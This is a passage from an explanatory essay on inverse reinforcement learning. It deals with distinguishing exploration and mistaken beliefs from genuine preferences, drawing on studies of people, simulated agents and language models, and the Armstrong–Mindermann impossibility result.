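The averages have no exact formula when the movement is non-linear, so Straub and colleagues approximate g by a straight line around each observed position and treat all the distributions as bell curves. They represent the demonstrator's belief by its average alone. With these approximations, the observer can compute the likelihood in a single pass through the record, then adjust the parameters to increase the likelihood. Fitting one set of parameters took between half a minute and two and a half minutes on average.

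The method was tested on four simulated tasks, with 100 random sets of parameters per task and 50 recorded movements per set. The baseline was a maximum-causal-entropy observer that assumes the demonstrator perceives the world perfectly. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by 100 per cent.

| Task | Observer that tracks beliefs | Baseline |
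|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These errors combine parameters for what the demonstrator cares about (effort and final speed) with parameters for how noisy its movements and perception are. In the reaching task, the baseline was especially bad at estimating the noise, so the gain shown in the table is probably too large for an observer that wants only the reward function. The simulated demonstrators also planned with the method that the observer assumed.

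### A detour towards the light

The *light-dark task* tests information-seeking. An agent moves around a flat room and has to be at a target after 50 steps. It gets only noisy readings of its own position, which are more accurate near a light. The standard deviation of a reading is σ times the horizontal distance from the light. If σ is 0.2, the standard deviation is 1 at a distance of five units, 0.2 at one unit and zero at the light.

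The light is on the far side of the room from the target, so the agent has to move away from its goal to see better. In a simplified case, the agent takes one reading and then heads for where it thinks the target is, so it misses by the error in the reading. The task penalises the square of the miss, which averages 1 for a reading taken five units from the light and 0.04 for one taken one unit away. A detour from five units to one is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for the extra effort is less than 0.96.

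Straub and colleagues add another possible reason to go there. Their agent minimises

(final distance from the target)² + Σ [ ½ · effort² + c · (distance from the light)² ]

If c is zero, the agent values the light only for helping it see, while a positive c means it also likes being near the light.

In 100 simulated runs, an agent with a c of 0 and a σ of 0.2 went towards the light and then to the target. Both observers correctly inferred where the target was. The observer that tracked beliefs also estimated c and σ at close to their true values, so it attributed the detour to poor visibility. The baseline got σ wrong and attributed the detour to a desire to be in the bright part of the room, which is the same mistake as assigning a reward to the window.

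Even a slight liking for the light can explain such a detour. If the detour takes 0.5 in extra effort and keeps the agent one unit from the light, rather than five, for ten steps, the gain is 10 × (25 − 1) × c, or 240c. Any c above about 0.002 would make the detour worthwhile for an agent with perfect vision.

The belief-tracking observer had less of an advantage in a broader test, in which Straub and colleagues drew 100 random sets of parameters, with both c and σ between 0.01 and 1. The two observers estimated c about equally well, and the baseline estimated the target more accurately. The baseline failed completely only on σ, which the belief-tracking observer estimated fairly well. Every agent in this test had at least a slight preference for the light, so the test didn't include the case in which the baseline had inferred a preference that the agent didn't have. The evidence that tracking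 beliefs improves the inferred *reward* in this task therefore comes from a single parameter setting.

The two motives are hard to separate because they lead to similar paths. When Straub and colleagues gave a preference for the light to an agent that already planned for its own uncertainty, its path barely changed. They also simulated an agent that ignored its uncertainty. It went to the light only if it preferred the light, and when it didn't go, its final positions were more scattered around the target. An observer can therefore learn something about the agent's vision from how much its final positions vary, even when the average path fits either explanation.

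Straub and colleagues also expect the approximations to make the method inaccurate when a belief has several separate peaks. In the two-door example, the belief has a peak at each door, and its average lies at the wall between them.

### Demonstrators with a wrong idea of the world

So far, the demonstrator has been uncertain but correct about how its environment works. *Inverse rational control* allows the demonstrator to be wrong. It assumes that the demonstrator acts sensibly according to its own model of the world, and estimates this model along with the rewards. In an example from Baylor College of Medicine, an animal checking whether fruit is ripe behaves as if some of it were, although none is.

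*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) simulates an animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. Food gives a reward of 1, opening a box subtracts 0.3, and each step between boxes subtracts 0.2. The animal knows how the task works but is wrong about the rates. In the first box, it thinks food appears with a probability of 0.2 per time step and disappears with a probability of 0.1, but the true probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05.

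A simplified version shows how such an error distorts the inferred costs. Suppose the animal has just emptied the first box. It ignores the coloured light and opens the box again as soon as the chance of food is higher than the cost of opening it.

| Time steps since emptying the box | Chance of food, according to the animal | True chance of food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 34% | 27% |
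| 3 | 44% | 37% |

The animal opens the box at step 2 when the cost of opening it is 0.3. An observer who assumes that the animal knows the true rates concludes that the cost is between 0.15 and 0.27, because the observer mistakes the animal's excessive optimism about the food for a lower cost.

Wu and colleagues' observer sees the colours as well as the actions, and estimates the animal's rates and costs together from 5,000 time steps. The estimates were close to the true values, but they overstated how often the animal expected food to appear and understated how often it expected food to vanish. A higher estimated cost of opening a box offset these errors. When Wu and colleagues simulated an animal with the estimated parameters, it chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between attempts.

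Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, removed the assumption that the observer sees what the demonstrator sees. In their task, a virtual firefly flashes briefly, and the agent has to stop close to where it was. The agent can judge its own speed only roughly, from the movement of the ground. Kwon and colleagues first trained a neural network to act well under a range of possible internal models and rewards. The observer then draws 50 samples of what the agent might have perceived, given its movements, and looks for the parameters that make the agent's actions most likely. With 500 recorded attempts of about 5 to 15 time steps each, the estimates closely matched the true parameters.

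Both tests used simulated agents whose structure the observer knew. In an earlier paper with the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) explain that this structure matters because an observer cannot uniquely infer both the rewards and the demonstrator's beliefs about the world without tight limits on the possible models. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) applies the approach to brain activity, which might eventually provide separate evidence about what an animal believes.

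The observer also has to know what the demonstrator is keeping track of. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes two feeding sites, only one of which is active at a time. The active site sometimes gives no food, and the other site can become active after any attempt. A single reward proves that a site was active, so the rewards before it add no information about which site is active now. Suppose an active site gives food half the time and the chance of a switch is 10 per cent. After a reward, the chance that the same site is active on the next attempt is 90 per cent, and it falls to 75, 58 and 43 per cent after one, two and three failures. If moving takes no time or effort, a forager who understands the task leaves after three failures, however many rewards came before. An observer who expects the forager to go by its average reward would be surprised to see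 it leave so soon after ten rewards, and might conclude that it no longer likes the food there.

### How people interpret a detour

People make these inferences all the time, and psychologists have compared their judgements with those of model observers. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

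In a study by Baker and colleagues, people watched a student walk past a food truck to a far spot where another truck could park, then walk back. Viewers tend to conclude that he likes Mexican food best, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. An observer who assumes that the student already knows where the trucks are can't reach that conclusion, because he would have had no reason to walk to the far spot and back. Baker and colleagues found that a model that infers beliefs and preferences together predicted people's ratings better than one that assumes the student knows everything.

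The student's walk doesn't show how strong his preference is, because that depends on how likely he thought he was to find the Mexican truck. Suppose that walking to the far spot costs 1, coming back costs 1, and he likes Lebanese food least. If p is the probability he gives to the Mexican truck being there, the walk is worthwhile only if he prefers Mexican to Korean food by more than

1 + 2 · (1 − p) / p

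| Chance he gives to the Mexican truck | Smallest preference that justifies the walk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 80% | 1.5 |

The walk therefore suggests either a strong preference or a confident belief, and viewers have to judge which from what they think a student would expect to see. Wu and colleagues point out that the hidden facts in this research stay fixed and become fully visible once the person looks. The food in their own boxes comes and goes, so their observer must track a changing belief.

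Ignorance also affects what an observer can learn from people who don't make a detour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe a noodle shop that is closed. Suppose there is an open café nearby, and an observer thinks a person is equally likely to prefer either place and, whichever they prefer, equally likely to know or not know about the closure. Half of all people would then go to the café because they prefer it, and another quarter would go because they prefer noodles but know the shop is closed. If the observer sees someone go to the café, there is therefore a one-in-three chance that this person prefers noodles. An observer who overlooked the possibility that the person knew about the closure would rule out a preference for noodles.

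Evans and colleagues also gave people the same records of choices that they gave their model. Like the model, people explained the choices partly by false beliefs and temptation rather than by preference alone. Both experiments used fictional characters, so they show how people interpret behaviour but not how often those interpretations are right for real demonstrators.

### Several explanations for one path

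In the two-door example, four quite different people could walk to the window every day. Let p be a person's confidence in the door that seems more likely, and let v be how much they enjoy being at the window. Walking there is worthwhile if

10 · (1 − p) + v > 1

| Demonstrator | Confidence in the better door | Enjoyment of the window | Value of going straight to a door | Value of looking first |
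|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea where the prize is | 50% | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Has a reliable tip but wrongly distrusts it | 80% | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Can see the prize from the start, but only dimly | 70% | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Knows where the prize is and likes the view | 100% | 1.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

An assistant should treat the four people differently. It could save the first person the walk by telling them which door to open. The second might need a reason to trust that tip. The third might only need glasses, and the fourth should go to the window.

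Errors in their choices could help an observer tell them apart, because a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes fewer errors when the options differ more in value. With a beta of 1, the first person looks on 98 per cent of days and the fourth on 62 per cent. But this depends on the fourth person's enjoyment, which is 1.5 here. If it were 5, looking first would be worth 14 and going straight to the door 10. The difference would be 4, the same as for the first person, and both would look on 98.2 per cent of days. An observer could not then distinguish them by how often they visited the window, however long it watched.

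The remaining evidence comes from the days when they skip the window. On those days, a person who knows where the prize is opens the right door, while a person who doesn't know opens the wrong one half the time. Similarly, the agent that never visited the light ended up scattered around its target. In 1,000 days, each person would skip the window about 18 times, and the one who doesn't know would open the wrong door on about nine of those days.

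## Telling exploration from a taste for novelty, in people and in trained AI agents

An observer who has learned to expect exploration can make the opposite mistake and treat a preference as exploration. One of the people who walked to the window every day went because they enjoyed the view. An observer making this mistake would assume they lacked information, label the doors for them, and expect the walks to stop.

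The uncertainty bonus shows how complete the confusion can be. The diner who rated meals out of 10 added 2σ to the estimate for each dish, which comes to 4/√(n + 1) points after n meals of it. Now take a diner who has no interest in learning but enjoys unfamiliar food, and whose extra enjoyment of a dish is 4/√(n + 1) points. The two diners choose by the same formula:

estimate + 2σ = estimate + 4/√(n + 1)

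If their estimates are the same, they order the stew with the same probability at every meal, so we can't tell them apart by watching for longer.

The difference matters to an assistant. Suppose a diner tries dish B, finds that it is worth 1 point, and has nine meals left at the restaurant. There are plenty of untried dishes, each worth 1 point with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. A diner who was exploring should stay with B and collect 9 points, because new dishes would bring only 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 on average. A diner who gets an extra 0.7 points of enjoyment from any new dish should keep trying new ones and collect 9 × 1.1 = 9.9 on average. An assistant that mistakes the explorer for a novelty lover loses them 5.4 points on average, and the opposite mistake loses 0.9. With these numbers it is safer to assume exploration, but a stronger taste for novelty would reverse that.

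Brain activity doesn't obviously separate the two either. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the model that best fitted people's choices gave unfamiliar pictures a higher starting value than familiar ones. This novelty bonus correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, and the brain's responses to novelty and to reward partly overlapped. These results are consistent with people enjoying novelty, but also with the brain encouraging exploration by treating new things as if they were rewarding.

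### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a demonstrator by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the demonstrator's competence and biases. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair that satisfies

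p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof picks the planner that produces π for every reward function. More data can't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the demonstrator would do in every state.

Suppose again that B turns out to be worth 0, and that the diner orders B once and then A nine times. All of these descriptions fit the record perfectly:

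| What the diner wants | How the diner chooses |
|---|---|
| Good food | Plans ahead and tries B for the information |
| Good food and new dishes | Picks whatever is best at this meal |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of orders |
| To place exactly these ten orders | Always picks the most rewarding action |
| To avoid exactly these ten orders | Always picks the least rewarding action |

An assistant that accepts all of them can do little to protect the diner. If it has no idea which of two dishes the diner likes, no policy guarantees a smaller average loss than tossing a coin at each meal, which loses half as much as always ordering the wrong dish.

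Preferring the simplest description does not settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The last three rows of the table do well on this measure because a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of them. Simplicity also can't rule out a demonstrator that wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always chooses badly, since a program that picks the smallest value is about as short as one that picks the largest.

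The other half of the argument is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. Their reasons are that human biases are intricate, that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate biases from preferences. All of that could be true even if the reasonable description were also the shortest way to generate the behaviour. One could argue the same way against physics, since a law that merely lists every event also fits all the evidence, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. This objection does not affect the case of the reversed reward function.

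Choosing the simplest explanation may even lead to the wrong reading of exploration, because a program for someone who picks the best dish at each meal and enjoys new dishes is probably shorter than one for someone who plans over belief states.

### What the impossibility result leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a preference or as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. People must share some of these assumptions already, because they often agree about what others want. In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) says that the result is relevant but not a reason for general scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for an algorithm to make sense of everything people have written about the subject. In his pessimistic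 scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for that, because the brain reuses the same machinery for both.

Novelty seeking looks like one of the entangled cases, given the overlap in the striatum. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, which might help because a bias may affect only one of them. For example, a diner who keeps ordering new dishes could be asked whether they would want an assistant to keep ordering new dishes for them. The answer would still need interpreting, but an explorer who had already found a good dish would have no reason to say yes.

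The tests below also depend on the normative assumption that the demonstrator is competent enough to value information less when there is less time to use it, and that its tastes don't change with the number of choices left. Without that assumption, the diner's choices could also be explained by a love of new food on every evening except the last. Such a taste is far-fetched for most demonstrators, but no record of choices can rule it out.

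### Changing what information is worth

Go back to the diner who knows that A is worth 0.6 and thinks that B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Let v be the extra enjoyment the diner gets from tasting something for the first time. With k meals left, trying B at once is better than never trying it if

v > 0.36 − 0.16 · k

The two middle columns of the table give the expected totals for a diner with no taste for novelty.

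| Meals left | Try B | Keep to A | Smallest v that justifies trying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.24 | 6 | −1.24 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.8 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The pure explorer tries B with three meals left but not with two, while someone who already knows and likes B orders it either way. With ten meals left, even a diner who dislikes unfamiliar food by a full point should try B, so we can infer almost nothing about v from the first order. People may well dislike unfamiliar options and still want to learn about them, and *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* names these two opposing motives in its title.

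Errors in the diner's choices don't help the observer tell exploration from a taste for novelty at the first meal. If the explorer and a novelty lover whose v is 0.7 both choose with a beta of 10, each orders B 83 per cent of the time at the first of ten meals. The novelty lover can enjoy the new dish just as well next week, so either diner loses only one meal's use of the information by waiting, which is worth 0.16. At the last meal, the explorer orders B 12 per cent of the time and the novelty lover 99 per cent, so a single order of B favours a taste for novelty by about 8 to 1.

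Shortening the horizon removes the value of information but leaves every other reason for ordering B. A diner who is simply optimistic enough to give B a 70 per cent chance of being good would also order it at the last meal.

**Supplying the information in advance** separates the explorer and the optimist from the diner with a v of 0.7. If a reliable friend reports that B is worth 0, the explorer and the optimist both order A, while the third diner still orders B once. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example in an appendix, in which Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him and think he has the better hand. The two reward functions are opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice knew that Bob's hand was weaker, she would call to win his money or fold to please him. Armstrong and Mindermann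 agree that watching her when she knows his cards would settle the question in practice, but add that people who judge her this way are already making many normative assumptions.

**Offering the choice again** shows whether the diner likes B itself. After a disappointing first taste, the explorer, the optimist and the novelty lover go back to A, so only someone who likes B orders it again.

The observer can also check **whether a good result ends the search**. Once the diner has a favourite worth 1, the highest possible value, the diner can learn nothing useful from trying a new dish.

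| Situation | Explorer | Optimist about B | Enjoys new dishes (v = 0.7) | Already likes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meal left | A | B | B | B |
| A friend reports that B is worth 0 | A | A | B once | B |
| Next meal after ordering B | A | A | A | B |
| Untried dish C joins a favourite worth 1 | Favourite | Favourite | C | Favourite |

In the first three rows, B is worth 0 to everyone except the diner who already likes it, and that diner ignores the friend. No single row separates all four diners, but the first two together do if one more order follows, because the novelty lover then goes back to A and the diner who likes B doesn't.

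### The horizon task

Psychologists have used the first of these tests on people. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) had 31 students each play 320 short games. Every game had two slot machines that gave between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's rewards varied around its average with a standard deviation of 8, and the two averages differed by 4 to 30 points.

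The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each game. In some games, the player had to try one machine once and the other three times, and in others, each machine twice. The player then had either one free choice or six, and knew in advance which. A player with only one free choice had no later choice in which to use what it revealed.

In ordinary records of behaviour, people usually choose what has worked out well before, so the options they know least about also tend to be the ones that looked bad. An observer then can't tell whether someone avoids an option because it is unfamiliar or because it disappointed them. The dictated plays in the horizon task solve this problem by letting the experimenters control how much the player knows about each machine. That control lasts only until the first free choice, so they analyse only that choice.

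With six choices left, players picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower, in effect giving it an 8-point bonus. For 25 of the 30 players in the analysis, this bonus was larger with six choices left than with one, and for 28 of them, choices were also more random. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people use both directed and random exploration.

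The single-choice games are as useful to an observer as the long ones. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the single-choice games provide a baseline for how much each person likes or avoids the unknown. If someone gave the less familiar machine a bonus of 3 points with one choice left and 8 with six left, the observer could attribute the extra 5 points to exploration and the other 3 to something else.

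The remaining 3 points may not reflect a taste for the unknown. Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, repeated the task with 39 people and added games in which the machines took points away. People explored about as much with losses as with gains. But in the loss games they also leaned towards the less familiar machine, by the same amount however many choices were left. Krueger and colleagues found that optimistic expectations explained this better than the usual theory that people seek risk when facing losses. Suppose a player expects a typical machine to take 30 points and gives that expectation the weight of one play. If both machines have averaged a loss of 50, the player's estimate is −40 for the machine played once and −45 for the machine played three times, so the less familiar machine looks 5 points better even if the player has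 no taste for the unknown.

Players also gave the unfamiliar machine a larger bonus than an ideal player would, and their randomness wouldn't have helped an ideal player. The excess bonus could reflect a taste for novelty that appears only in long games, or a miscalculation of the value of information. The experiment alone doesn't show which, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem predicts this kind of ambiguity.

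*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that directed exploration correlates with how people discount later rewards, while random exploration doesn't, which fits the idea that directed exploration is about the future. A personality questionnaire can't replace the test, since *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* found no link between personality and model-based exploration. People also tend to repeat their last choice whatever they think of it, so in the restaurant, a diner who orders B again out of habit would seem to like it. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* found that accounting for this tendency made the estimate of directed exploration easier to interpret.

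The assumption about competence also fails for some demonstrators. Rats given a version of the task explored for information, but their exploration changed with the horizon in the opposite direction from people's, so an observer who applied the human rule to a rat would draw the wrong conclusion.

### People who search with nothing left to gain

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, came close to testing whether a good result ends the search. Their participants moved through a network of 61 images by choosing among three actions at each one. They had to find a goal five times and knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The layout made it almost certain that each person would keep reaching the same goal, and the experimenters had assigned that goal's value at random. Of the 57 people in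 the analysis, 17 found the 4-franc goal first and knew nothing better existed.

One action led away from the goals into a region of 50 images, where most actions jumped to another of the 50 at random. This imitates the *noisy TV problem*, in which an agent rewarded for meeting new or surprising things may watch a screen of random pictures forever. Seeking information and seeking novelty usually produce the same behaviour, but here an agent that seeks information loses interest once it has worked out that the jumps are random, while one that seeks novelty keeps coming back. One common definition of a state's novelty is minus the logarithm of its share of the agent's visits to all states. Counting only visits within the region, each of 50 equally common images has a novelty of ln(50) ≈ 3.9, however long the agent has been watching.

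People behaved more like the novelty seekers. Those who had found only the 2-franc goal searched for about as long in the fifth round as in the second. Simulated agents that sought novelty reproduced the main patterns. Some of the 17 people with nothing to gain also kept visiting the random region. Poor memory probably doesn't explain this, because 30 of the 57 people could later draw the whole route to the goal.

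But the less people had to gain, the less they explored. A fixed taste for novelty would have appeared equally in all three groups, so Modirshanechi and colleagues argue that optimism about finding something better controls how strongly novelty attracts people. In their account, novelty seeking is a rough method of searching for rewards, and it doesn't switch off completely when there is nothing left to find. In an earlier experiment, people preferred rarely visited places even when they knew exactly how to reach them. *Novelty is not surprise* makes the related point that visiting unfamiliar places is a natural way to look for a goal that is sure to exist somewhere.

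Modirshanechi and colleagues call this behaviour overexploration, which assumes that the participants wanted money rather than entertainment. If the people in the 4-franc group enjoyed looking at the pictures, they explored as much as they wanted to.

Whether someone explores to reduce uncertainty or out of a taste for novelty may also depend on age, as Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*. An observer who fits an exploration model to adults and applies it to children could therefore mistake one motive for the other.

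### Agents that training rewarded for being random

Trained AI agents are easier to test than people. An experimenter can observe an agent's first choice a hundred times by clearing its memory and rerunning it from the same starting point. In the two-dish example, 100 copies of the explorer at the last meal would order B about 12 times, and 100 copies of the novelty lover would order it about 99 times. The developers also know what they rewarded in training, which is useful evidence but doesn't settle what the agent pursues, because an agent can learn habits that happened to earn reward.

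Developers often reward randomness directly by adding a bonus for the entropy of the agent's choices, which keeps the agent trying different actions during training. An agent that learns this objective perfectly ends up with a Boltzmann policy, and the usual IRL model is then correct. With a weight of 0.1 on entropy, an agent choosing between options worth 0.6 and 0.5 takes the worse one 27 per cent of the time. None of the four tests changes that figure, because the agent has nothing to find out, so an observer who expects exploration would be wrong to treat these choices as experiments.

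Developers can also test a language model by changing its *sampling temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into each output. A model that picks an option 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it about 12 per cent of the time at 0.5. A deliberate trial should occur at least as often after the change, because the model already gives that action the highest probability.

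*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses the same kind of maximum-entropy model to test whether a system is pursuing a given goal. Its measure, MEG, is based on how much better one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The researcher can avoid descriptions like the one in which a diner wants only to place the orders they placed by defining the goal over outcomes and leaving out the system's own actions, so that not every policy counts as the perfect pursuit of some goal.

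Exploration can still mislead a measure of this kind. If we assume that the diner who ordered B once and A nine times knew both values from the start, the best-fitting maximum-entropy model gives A a probability of 0.9. This improves on random guessing by 0.53 bits per meal out of a possible 1, so a diner who made no mistakes appears only about half as goal-directed as possible. If the model includes what the diner knew at each meal, the score rises to 1. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* reports only small tests, and how well the measure works on large neural networks is still unknown.

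### Agents that training rewarded for novelty

Other training methods reward an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited, or for encountering outcomes it failed to predict. These methods help when the reward developers care about is rare, as in a maze with a single prize. Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), for example, studies exploration when a model generates answers and when developers train it further by reinforcement learning.

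For these agents, it may be right to interpret exploration as a preference for novelty. The reward they maximised in training included a term for novelty, so an observer who recovers that term has recovered part of the training objective. An observer who interprets the exploration as information-gathering would predict that the agent stops exploring once it knows the environment. Modirshanechi and colleagues' random region is a good test of this prediction, because novelty-seeking agents keep returning to it.

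The developers may not want to keep the novelty term. They usually added it to aid training, so an observer who passes the inferred reward function on to the next agent would turn that aid into a goal. The agent's taste for novelty may also fade during training. If the bonus is 1/√n for a state visited n times, it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the 10,000th, and by the end of training in a small environment the agent may be acting almost entirely on the ordinary reward. The observer would need to put the agent in a new environment to find out whether it had learned a general attraction to unfamiliar things.

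### Agents that learned to gather information

An agent can also learn to explore because exploring leads to more reward later. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains language-model agents this way, using a method called LaMer, on two puzzle games (Sokoban and Minesweeper), online shopping and simulated household tasks. These agents behaved in more varied ways and succeeded more often than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. In Minesweeper, exploring is clearly useful because uncovering a square shows how many mines are next to it.

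Like the explorer at the restaurant, a trained agent that explores as a means to an end should explore less when it has one attempt left than when it has several, and stop when someone tells it the answer. If it doesn't, the observer still can't conclude that it likes novelty. An agent that always had three attempts in training may have learned to use the first one to explore, and may do so out of habit even when the instructions allow only one. The observer can identify such a habit by checking whether more training with varied numbers of attempts removes it.

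Good performance doesn't show that an agent explores. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit problems through imitation and reinforcement learning. Both methods improved the models, and the improvement carried over to runs six times as long as those in training. But after examining the models' choices, the researchers linked the gains to more sophisticated exploitation of what the models already knew. An observer who assumed that these agents explored like a UCB learner would look for information about reward gaps in exploratory trials that the agents had mostly skipped.

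### When language models explore too little

Much of the recent research finds that language models explore less than they should, which creates a different problem for the observer. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models a limited number of tries in several search tasks, and simple explore-then-exploit programs beat them in every task, whatever the limit. In one task, the model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve by choosing points and asking for the curve's height at each. It often settled early on a small peak and spent most of its remaining tries nearby.

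An observer using the standard Boltzmann model would take a long run of choices near one place as evidence of a strong preference for it, but the language model had only stopped exploring too early. Waiting for the demonstrator to settle doesn't help here, because it has settled on the wrong place. The detailed account of this behaviour is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and may not apply to the most capable agents of 2026.

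The wording of a task also affects exploration. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that gave only a general objective with prompts that included an instruction to explore. An agent that tries new options under the second kind of prompt may be following that instruction, so an observer should read the prompt before inferring curiosity or a plan.

The names of the options also affect exploration. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models bandit problems in which the labels on the arms suggested how much reward each would give. Informative labels made the models explore less. This helped when the labels were right, but severely reduced performance when they were wrong.

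Suppose an agent treats a promising label on an arm as equivalent to ten earlier rewards of 1 from that arm. The arm's true average reward is 0.3, and the agent knows that another arm averages 0.6. After n typical pulls, the agent's estimate for the labelled arm is (10 + 0.3n)/(10 + n), which falls below 0.6 only at the fourteenth pull. An observer who sees only the first ten choices will see the agent choose the labelled arm every time, and could easily conclude that the agent likes whatever the label names.

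Swapping the labels tests this explanation. If the agent follows the label to the other arm, the label rather than the payoffs is driving the choice. The observer has to watch for longer to find out whether the label acts as a belief or a taste, since enough bad payoffs should change a belief but not a taste.

### Inferring what a language model was trained to want

These problems matter for attempts to apply IRL to language models. Developers train these models partly on human feedback, and the resulting reward function is hard to inspect. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes IRL as a way to reconstruct the training objectives from examples of behaviour. A survey from the same year, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treats IRL more broadly as a tool for the later stages of training.

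A model that answers a question in one step takes few exploratory actions that an observer could misread, while an agent working through a long task takes many. A programming agent may open twenty files before it changes a line. If the observer assumes that the agent already knew where the error was, it will infer that opening files is rewarding in itself. A new agent trained on the inferred reward function would then open files even after it had found the error. Telling the first agent where the error is and counting the files it still opens would show how much of the inferred reward comes from mistaking search for a taste for opening files.

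With software, one can also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code shows which Alice wants the money, even though both call. Reading the code works only if the variable names mean what they appear to mean, and a neural network has no variable names. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes applying its measure to a network's internal states as a next step. For an exploring agent, the aim would be to find an internal estimate of its own uncertainty, change it, and see whether the agent still tries the new dish.
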